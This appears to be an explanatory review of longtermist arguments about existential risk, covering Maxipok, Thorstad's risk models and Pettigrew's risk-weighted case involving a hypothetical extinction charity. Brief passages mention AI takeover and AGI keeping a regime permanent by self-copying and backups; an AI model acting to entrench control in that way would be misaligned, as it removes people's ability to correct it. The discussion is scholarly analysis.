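MacAskill and Assadi's first general objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose only valorium matters and the groups that make it control 10% of all resources. The future is then worth about 10% of the maximum. Their share, and so the future's value, could be anything from 0 to 100%, and people today might influence it by giving better moral views slightly more weight when settlement begins. Individuals can also divide their own resources between selfish and moral aims, which creates more intermediate outcomes.

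Dividing resources among groups is less of a problem if value has a low upper limit, since a modest share might be enough to get close to that limit. This is true only if the other groups don't use their shares to create suffering.

One reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that dividing resources among a very large number of groups would support Dichotomy. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of making valorium. The share of resources used well has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points with ten equal groups, but only 0.03 points with a million. With a million groups, nearly every surviving future would therefore be worth about 10% of the maximum, and the main aim would be to survive until the division.

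This gives surviving futures a single typical value, but it doesn't show that the value is fixed. If an early treaty or a widely used AI system raised every group's chance of making valorium from 10% to 11%, nearly every surviving future would be worth 11%. The reader's assumption that the average would be hard to influence is plausible after the groups have separated, but much less so beforehand, when a single decision can affect all of them.

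Another reader thought the value of a surviving future would depend mostly on whether humanity reflects thoroughly on morality, and on what share of resources people then use according to the conclusions. Without that reflection, the reader expected the future to be worth very little. On this view, failing to reflect would be close to an existential catastrophe, but the share of resources can still vary continuously.

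### Uncertainty about value

The other general objection is that nobody knows which theory of value is correct. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. Under the first, the future is worth either 0 or 1, while under the second, any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Combining them gives a 40% chance of a value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the overall distribution no longer has two separate clusters.

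MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument can fail if more is at stake under one theory than under the other. Suppose the good futures on the first theory are worth 1,000 instead of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, every future on the second theory is close to zero, so the combined distribution has two clusters after all, one near 0 and one near 1,000.

They therefore ask whether the theories that support Dichotomy also imply higher stakes. Societies could fail to converge even if there were objective moral truths, because people can ignore them. So a failure to converge wouldn't mean that there are no such truths and that little is at stake as a result. One reader added that someone can reject objective moral truths and still think that helping the poor matters just as much.

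An upper limit on value also gives no reason to expect higher stakes. Philosophers have proposed several ways to put different theories of value on one scale, such as assuming that the theories agree on the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes, or on how bad it is to stub a toe. MacAskill and Assadi consider five of these methods. With a reasonable limit, none of the five makes the best futures better on a bounded theory than on an unbounded one.

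Extremity of the Best can imply higher stakes. If the stubbed toe is equally bad on every theory, the best futures are far more valuable on a theory that ranks valorium far above everything else. But the same method gives even more weight to more extreme theories. Suppose someone has 10% credence that the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, 1% that they are 100,000 times better, and 0.1% that they are ten billion times better. Multiplying each factor by its credence gives 100, 1,000, and ten million. The least likely theory gets the most weight, and a still more extreme one might outweigh it. MacAskill and Assadi see this as a reason to distrust the method, and they note that the division of resources would undermine Dichotomy in any case.

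This makes it unlikely that Dichotomy describes every possible future. But people may still be unable to choose among the intermediate futures, because an improvement made today might disappear long before most of the future takes place.

### Do improvements wash out?

If every effect except extinction fades with time, survival should come first even without Dichotomy. Vance (2013) argues in *Comments on A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* that posthumans (our much more intelligent successors) can change anything they dislike about their society, while nobody can reverse extinction. On this view, people today should leave decisions about values to successors who will know more.

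Strictly speaking, this supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, which MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS: maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed every human could continue such a civilisation. If the effects of the AI's goals also faded over time, preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority. In the forum debate that Tremlett hosted, one participant thought that most of the risk of extinction for all intelligent life originating on Earth came from future wars.

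Washing out greatly changes the world government example. Suppose the future lasts a billion years at a steady value, and the harm ends completely if the government ever falls. With a 1% chance of falling each century, the government lasts about 10,000 years on average. A 5% loss over that time removes only 0.00005% of the future's value, so eliminating a 1% risk of extinction is 20,000 times as important as preventing that loss. The harm would be worse than the extinction risk only if the government's chance of falling stayed below about one in two million per century.

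That might be possible through the two routes to lock-in that MacAskill described at the symposium, AI enforcement and the settlement of space, though it sounds impossible for any government in history. He and Assadi add that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep a constitution unchanged because AI systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and compare their current goals with the originals. In space, attackers would have to cross enormous distances and find their targets, while defenders could create clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

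Short-lived events could also matter if they happened just before such a lock-in. A dictator might take power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AGI that makes his rule permanent. At the symposium, MacAskill called a lock-in this century considerably more likely than extinction, but he and Assadi claim only that it is at least as likely.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that AGI could keep a society from changing. An AI that kept learning about the world might change its plans, and its concepts could shift, changing what its stated goal meant. Rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, which would give a regime occasional chances to collapse. Restoring the AI from an old backup would undo some of these changes, but a system that never learned might not be able to handle new threats.

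These objections make it hard to believe that any particular lock-in would certainly last for a billion years, but the case against the world government holds at a much lower probability. If there is a 20% chance that the government never falls, the expected loss is 1% of the future's value, as much as the extinction risk the government removes. Vance's argument that successors can correct our mistakes has the same weakness, because it applies only if the people in power want the mistakes corrected or other people can correct them.

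### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Defenders can accept all this and still think Maxipok is useful. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling the principle false, because a rule of thumb can't be true or false. He thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow, which one invented case of failure does little to show.

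MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter version of Maxipok, which claims that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with nearly the greatest possible overall impact must also have close to the greatest possible existential impact. They suggest thresholds of 90% of the maximum for overall impact and 88% for existential impact. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have accepted this version even when he generally believed in Maxipok. Before giving up Maxipok, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions. He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi don't directly argue that looking for such actions would do more good on average than following Maxipok.

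He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. He suggests that most harmful lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. If the world government's expected loss of 5% comes from a 5% chance of a tyranny that destroys almost all value, then forming the government would raise existential risk from 1% to 5%, and someone following Maxipok would correctly refuse to form it.

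This is the best reply to the example, because real decisions about permanent institutions probably involve a small chance of disaster more often than a guaranteed loss of exactly 5%. It also depends on how much value must be lost before an outcome counts as a catastrophe. A tyranny that left 5% of the value would be a catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt's standard, but not by the SF model's threshold of 0.001. He accepts that some lock-ins would be less drastic, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't.

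Forethought's *Against Maxipok* proposes that people instead work on "grand challenges", which are events where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a decision would qualify if it changed S by 0.08 percentage points or F by 0.01 points. This rule covers everything that matters, but nobody can measure a change of 0.01 points in F. A reader objected that Maxipok is little easier to apply, since we don't know whether stopping AI development or continuing it is safer. The grand challenges rule faces at least as much uncertainty, because comparing those options under it also requires estimating how good the futures in which humanity survives would be.

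Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. A reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia could all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. If each instead tried to secure its preferred future, the competition could be dangerous. Tremlett's symposium included a similar argument that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition, and MacAskill agreed.

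Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would be easier to agree on than a shared vision of the future: postponing irreversible decisions, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and requiring countries to reauthorize major treaties. The governments in their example could give the new world government powers that expire unless the member countries renew them. If this cut the chance of permanent authoritarian control to 10%, the expected loss would be 0.5% and forming the government would be worthwhile. Someone following Maxipok would have no reason to insist on the expiry clause, because the risk of extinction falls to zero with or without it.

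## What is a reduction in risk worth if the danger returns?

In the world government example, a civilisation that survives this century keeps the rest of its future. If similar dangers return every century, surviving this one is worth much less, because a later catastrophe may soon destroy whatever was saved.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, studies this with a model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth v. Every century also carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing more of value happens. Humanity gets this century's value with probability 1 − r, the next century's with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

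V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 1%, it is worth 99.

### A cut that lasts one century

Suppose a project lowers only this century's risk, by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survivors get this century's value and then face the same future again, so surviving is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The project is therefore worth

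fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out of the project's value, because in a more dangerous world the project prevents more catastrophes, but each would have destroyed a proportionally less valuable future.

| | r = 20% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 100v |
| Rise in the chance of surviving if this century's risk is halved | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain from halving this century's risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |
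| Gain from halving the risk in every century | 5v | 100v |
| Gain from doubling the value of every century | 4v | 99v |

Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one extra century. If projects lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, they do less good in a more dangerous world. A one-point reduction is worth v when the risk is 1% and 0.05v when it is 20%.

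Thorstad uses this to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. They usually treat the first belief as support for the second. In this model, a higher level of risk either makes no difference to the value of reducing it or lowers that value.

### A permanent cut

Halving the risk in every century raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v if r is 20%, and from 99v to 199v if r is 1%. Doubling the value of every century raises it to 8v and 198v. Halving the risk is always better by exactly v, which hardly matters when r is small. The two improvements are nearly equal because humanity continues until a catastrophe stops it, so halving the risk roughly doubles the expected number of centuries. When an activity ended after ten stages regardless, people could not gain more time by being safer.

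Cutting every century's risk by a fraction f is worth (v/r) × f/(1 − f). If r is 1%, permanently lowering it to 0.99% is worth 1.01v, slightly more than eliminating only this century's risk, so how long a reduction lasts can matter more than its size.

Few projects can guarantee a permanent reduction in risk. Eliminating the risk for N centuries is worth N × v, where v is the value of one century, so an institution that kept humanity safe for 300 years would add the value of only three centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now. Even a permanent cut can be worth little if the danger is high. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth 0.56v, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

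### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad's later paper *High risk, low reward* includes several rates of growth in value from one century to the next. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%.

| Value of the nth century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
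| n × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| n² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| n³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The last row could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed. Growth makes risk reduction more valuable at every level of danger, but it adds the least value where the danger is greatest, because humanity is then unlikely to reach the best centuries.

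Halving the risk forever is worth about as much as doubling v if every century has the same value, but it is also worth more if later centuries are more valuable. If the nth century is worth n × v and r is 1%, halving the risk forever makes the future about four times as valuable, whereas doubling v makes it twice as valuable. The difference arises because the extra centuries that safety brings come late, when each is worth more.

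### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks people who estimate a high risk today have one plausible way to defend the astronomical importance of reducing it. They can argue that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a short dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety if humanity survives. He takes the phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, starting with this one, and the risk then falls from r to a much lower level forever. Let V_safe be the value of the future from that point. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

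fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first part is what humanity gains during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than fv. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. It includes (1 − r)^(N−1) because humanity must still survive the other dangerous centuries after this one. If the risk is 20% in each dangerous century, cutting this century's risk by 10% has the following value.

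| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

*High risk, low reward* illustrates the question with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, spending a great deal to survive it makes sense. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

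When the dangerous period is short, the same percentage cut in risk is worth more if today's risk is higher, as people usually assume. With two dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 16v if the present risk is 20% and 2v if it is 2%. So safety work is most valuable when risk is high for the next century or two and low from then on.

### The case against lasting safety

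Thorstad finds that combination hard to defend. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful new technology. Later technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow.

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its inventions, and Ord has suggested that it might acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that neither explains how such changes would reduce the risk enough. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everybody equally, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so its reason to prevent extinction would be at most twenty times as strong. Even if the risk fell in proportion, from 20% to 1%, the table's first row would apply. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

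Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with an engineered virus could probably get it to Mars too. Colonies several light years apart might have years of warning, but they won't exist for many millennia, and the argument works only if the dangerous period is short.

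Thorstad also doubts that risk will follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling as societies grow richer and spend more on safety. He adds that safety research can create danger, since technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the important argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. This is a large omission because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of the total risk. People who fear that AI might become powerful enough to take over the world have some reason to think that a well-controlled AI could prevent engineered pandemics, though this doesn't show that anyone would build and use it that way.

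### How likely does safety have to be?

Lasting safety could still happen even if the arguments for it are weak, and even a small chance of it can account for most of the expected value. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, with a 99% chance that it stays there forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% from next century onwards. Surviving this century is worth about 105v, compared with 5v if the risk were certain to stay at 20%, and 95% of that 105v comes from the unlikely case. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 2.1v instead of 0.1v.

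This reply depends on uncertainty about *later* risk. If the risk is a constant r, a percentage cut is worth fv whatever r is, so uncertainty about r doesn't change the cut's expected value. A very low r would mean a longer expected future, but the project would also prevent less risk.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that r is constant but completely unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is 1/2. Surviving is evidence that r is low, so the chance falls to 1/3 in the second century, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1), which falls so slowly that the expected number of centuries is infinite. Yet cutting this century's risk by 10% is still worth only 0.1v.

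The result is very different if the risk declines. If it starts at 20% and halves every century, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from these dangers. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises that chance to 66.7%. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries, the cut is worth about 160,000v.

So the dispute is mainly about how likely the risk is to fall very low and stay there. Thorstad asks for a convincing account of how that would happen, while his critics' argument works as long as the probability is not extremely small.

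### Three mistakes in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the working paper that led to *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to other people's published figures.

In 2013, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives in all. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad says this makes the first mistake he identifies, which is to focus on cumulative risk, in this case over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many writers who make this kind of argument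 estimate for this century.

If the reduction affects only this century and the risk stays at 20%, the constant-risk model values it at 50 lives instead of 100 million. If the risk stays at 1%, the model values the reduction at 1,000 lives.

But a project doesn't have to bring about the later safety itself. If there is a 1% chance that people who survive this century will face almost no risk afterwards, Bostrom's reduction is worth about a million lives. That possibility outweighs the 50 lives as long as its probability is above one in two million. Some lineages have faced such low risk in nature. Nautiluses, for example, have existed for about 500 million years. They are a favourable example, though, because most lineages that old have died out, and humans, unlike nautiluses, also face risks from weapons they invent.

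The second mistake is ignoring background risk. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three estimates of the biological risk gives a cost of $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates this cost with other dangers included.

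| What the spending achieves | Total risk 20% a century | Total risk 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less biological risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| 1% less biological risk in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The top right figure matches the original by coincidence. The original formula multiplies one century's reduction by a future of 10,000 centuries. At a total risk of 1%, the permanent reduction lasts about 100 centuries on average, and each catastrophe prevented saves about 100 more centuries, so the multiplier is again about 100 times 100, or 10,000.

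Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. If the reduction in risk lasts only one century, saving a year of life costs more than that under most of the assumptions he tries. The spending may still be worthwhile for a rich government, since every figure in the table is below the $250,000 that American agencies' valuations imply for a year of life.

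An average future of a million years is not unreasonable either. A one in 400 chance of lasting as long as nautiluses have, about 500 million years, would by itself add 1.25 million years to the average. Nearly all the value would again come from an outcome that probably won't happen.

Thorstad's third complaint is that estimates of future population usually assume that people will fill the space available. MacAskill, for example, has suggested that 5 × 10^16 people could still be born on Earth. But demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink, perhaps permanently. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually average 1.66 children each. Every generation would then be about a fifth smaller than the last, and only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Persistently low fertility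 limits the number of future people much as a constant risk does, and raising fertility could be worth more than preventing extinction.

Population growth also matters in space. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health with spending it on preventing extinction, assuming that settlers eventually spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction did more good if the long-run risk was below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changes one assumption, so that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anybody leaves for the next star, and the threshold falls to about 0.15% a century.

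Some groups may keep having many children, and new technology may make parenthood easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. He accepts that populations of digital minds might behave differently, because their designers could make them want to expand.

### Do the corrections make enough difference?

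In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that preventing a catastrophe can have great value even if humanity will probably never reach lasting safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity reaches it after avoiding a given catastrophe. Preventing that catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if near-perfect safety were certain to follow. If there is only a 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe, the value falls by another factor of 100. The remaining value is still enormous if the future could hold 10^52 lives, which is one of Bostrom's estimates.

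This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the long-term future because one constant-risk model gives a low value, but it is less convincing as a general method. It works only if the probability of a larger future falls more slowly than its size increases, and nobody knows whether that is true for a future of 10^52 lives. In everyday life, more extravagant promises are usually less likely to come true. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to a small chance of infinite value. But if any chance of infinite value counts, almost every action has infinite expected value, and the calculation can no longer rank actions.

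The reply also changes what supporters of safety work have to believe. Besides thinking that a disaster is likely and that the future could be long, they now have to think there is a non-negligible chance that something will later make civilisation almost perfectly safe.

### Twenty scenarios

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a more flexible model, which Muñoz Morán describes in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. It works in years instead of centuries and combines four paths that the risk could follow over time with five for the value of each year. In one example, the risk is about 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, and humanity can last at most 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth as much in this example as 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

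The main results use a much smaller improvement, which cuts the existing risk by 0.01%. The table shows how much this improvement is worth if its effect lasts five years, measured in years of today's world. "Logistic" means that value rises quickly and then levels off.

| Path of the risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
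| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The highest figure is about 100 million times the lowest. Growth in value accounts for most of the difference, but it has its full effect only if the danger passes. If value stays constant, the improvement is worth 18 times as much in a time of perils as under constant risk, and if value grows cubically, about 160,000 times as much. A second dangerous period lowers the results by only about a fifth. A gradual decline in risk hardly raises the value of the improvement, because the risk falls too slowly to lengthen the expected future much.

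The table also keeps the risk after the time of perils fixed at 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, and this assumption matters at least as much. It is the least safe future in Thorstad's own table. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is around 10^−43. If the later risk were a hundred times lower and nothing else cut the future short, the improvement would be worth about a hundred times as much with constant value, and about 100 million times as much with cubic growth. The table therefore can't show that reducing risk has only modest value, since it assumes that civilisation never becomes very safe.

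Muñoz Morán also varies how long the reduction in risk lasts. Extending it from five years to 50 makes it nearly ten times as valuable in every scenario. Extending it from 50 years to 500 makes it 6.4 times as valuable if risk and value are constant, but only 2.4 times as valuable in a time of perils with cubic growth, because the danger there ends after a century. A temporary reduction can do almost as much good as a permanent one if it lasts until the danger has passed.

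He suspects that few projects reduce risk for more than fifty years. Governments repeal laws, and somebody else might have taken the same step a little later. If another group would have got the same safety law passed five years later, a campaign that succeeds today reduces the risk for only five years, even if the law stays in force for a century.

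## Does aversion to risk favour preventing extinction?

Every calculation so far has ranked options by expected value, which places a 50% chance of 100 units above a guaranteed 49. Many people would still take the 49. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. It seems reasonable for her to choose the 49, and someone who agrees may want to be cautious about humanity's future too.

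### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits Sheila's choice, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts from the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best,

risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

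If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. For a cautious person, r(p) is lower than p, and a convenient choice is r(p) = p^k with k above 1. When k is 2, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, so the risky reserve is worth 25 species to Sheila. She should choose the safe reserve if her k is above 1.03.

This differs from the risk aversion in Jones's models, which came from the falling value of extra consumption. Here each extra unit is worth as much as the last, and the person is cautious because of how they treat probabilities.

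A famous example from the economist Maurice Allais suggests that people have this second kind of caution. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 11% of the utility of $1 million is more than 10% of the utility of $5 million. The second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both preferences. Buchak's theory fits both, for example if k is 2 and utility is the square root of the prize.

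Whether these preferences are rational is a separate question. Some people explain them as a wish to avoid the regret of giving up a sure million. Expected utility theory can account for that regret by treating it as part of the outcome.

### When extinction is the worst that can happen

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival leads to a future worth F. The risk-weighted value is then

S^k × F.

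With S at 80%, F at 10% and k at 2, the total is 0.064 instead of 0.08. Multiplying F by 1.01 still raises the total by 1%, but multiplying S by 1.01 now raises it by about 2%. In general, a small percentage rise in survival increases the total by about k times as much as the same percentage rise in F.

Since the chance of surviving a total hazard H is e^(−H), raising it to the power k gives e^(−kH). A planner with k = 2 therefore behaves like an expected-value planner who thinks every hazard is twice as large. For the activity that adds 1 unit per stage at a 1% risk, the best number of stages falls from about 100 to about 50, and the chance of survival rises from 37% to 61%. Doubling the reward per stage and halving the risk per stage are still equally good for someone who can choose the number of stages. When the number is fixed, halving the hazard is better than doubling the reward once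 cumulative risk passes 50%, compared with 75% for an expected-value planner.

Risk aversion doesn't rule out every project that lowers S to raise F. The project that lowered S from 80% to 78% and raised F from 10% to 11% is still worthwhile unless k is above about 3.8.

The formula treats F as a single known value. If F is an average of very different futures, a cautious planner also has a reason to make the outcome of survival more predictable. Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth 0.02 or one worth 0.18. With S at 80% and k at 2, the risk-weighted value is 0.038. Eliminating extinction risk would raise it to 0.060, while guaranteeing that survival leads to the average future, worth 0.10, would raise it to 0.064. An expected-value planner would see no benefit in that guarantee.

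### When survival could be worse than extinction

Now suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth −100, perhaps because a permanent tyranny makes most lives miserable. The expected value is 70 − 30, or +40. With k at 2, the risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2.

Extinction is worth 0, so a planner this cautious would slightly prefer it to certain survival. The planner would prefer survival only if the good future were at least 71% likely, compared with 50% for an expected-value planner. Caution favours extinction here because extinction is now the safe option, like the reserve with 49 species, and no longer the worst outcome.

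The planner should still support a small reduction in extinction risk. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and the same 70–30 split afterwards, the risk-weighted value is −10.9. Raising the chance of survival to 81% improves this to −10.5. The planner would rank certain extinction above either gamble, but nobody can choose certain survival or certain extinction, so the effect of small changes matters more in practice.

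### Pettigrew's argument

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and making that future good. Its supporters usually defend it by appealing to expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of what makes a future good, which he takes to be total happiness minus total suffering, but asks what happens if a donor uses Buchak's theory instead of expected value. His model has four possible futures, whose value is measured in years of extremely happy life.

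| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness for 10 billion people at a time | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery for 10 billion people at a time | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The donor can keep the money or give it to one of two invented charities. The Happy Future Fund would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation would raise it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The chances of the other futures change in proportion.

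The Happy Future Fund clearly has the highest expected value, adding the equivalent of about a billion years of very happy life. With k at 1.5, the order reverses and the Quiet End Foundation comes first. Someone with this moderate level of caution would prefer 36 species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none.

The reversal happens because p^k greatly shrinks small chances of very good outcomes. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. When k is 1.5, its weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

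In this model the donor changes their choice when k reaches about 1.4. If the two extreme futures had chances of 10% and 0.1%, their ratio would be the same, but k would have to reach about 3. Someone who thinks a wonderful future is reasonably likely therefore needs to be much more cautious for the argument to apply to them.

The result is also sensitive to the chance of the miserable future. If this were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, k would have to exceed 200, because the near-certain mediocre future would then matter more than the remote danger of misery. In an online exchange, one critic doubted that the miserable future was as likely as assumed. The critic argued that people might escape it by suicide, and that rulers able to prevent this could just as easily make everyone happy. Pettigrew accepted that the result is fairly sensitive to this probability, but answered that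 people often go on living when their lives are not worth living, out of hope, attachment to others or an instinct for survival.

The conclusion is less sensitive to other changes. With k at 1.5 or more, Pettigrew gets the same ranking for any probability of extinction. Counting animals or digital minds changes little, because they too could suffer in enormous numbers. Adding value for art and science, which a miserable future would lack, can put the Happy Future Fund ahead. With k at 1.5, this happens if these goods make the happy future about three times as valuable, but with k at 1.6 even an eightfold increase is not enough. If both charities also spend money on improving surviving futures, a donor with k at 1.5 soon prefers the Happy Future Fund again, while more cautious donors may not.

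Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, but hopes the argument will make people think harder about how risk should affect moral decisions. One could reject his account of value, the move from expected value to Buchak's theory, or the probabilities.

The critic thought the argument gave a good reason to reject Buchak's theory. The theory's main appeal is that it fits ordinary judgments about risk, but ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one was far more likely. Pettigrew replied that maximising expected value also leads to strange choices when enormous futures have tiny probabilities, and that people might be rejecting his account of value instead of Buchak's theory. But the critic's example assumes only that the worst future is as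 bad as the best one is good, which people with many different moral views could accept. The objection is strong against someone who adopts the theory because of cases like Sheila's, but weaker against someone who has independent reasons for thinking that cautious choices are rational.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew also argues that morality may require the same choice from everyone, because these decisions affect other people.

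He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. If she falls, they will all be badly injured. All eight value the summit and fear injury equally, but five would accept the risk and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could harm them. Since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, even a bold donor might have to choose as a cautious one would.

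Buchak's own principle is stricter. When we don't know someone's attitude to risk, she thinks we should choose for them using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Mogensen illustrates this with her example of an acquaintance whose injury is either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. Under Buchak's principle, we should use ice if we can't ask the acquaintance about their attitude to risk.

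Nobody can ask future people how much risk they would accept, so Buchak thinks decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should be very cautious. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the most that is reasonable. That weighting corresponds to a k of about 2.6. With that k, certain survival in the 70–30 example would be better than extinction only if the good future were at least 76% likely.

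Pettigrew finds this default too strong. He points out that a reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose all nuclear power, yet a government may still build nuclear power stations if the great majority think the benefits are worth the danger. He would combine everyone's attitudes to risk into a single attitude, giving extra weight to those of cautious people, and apply it to total welfare.

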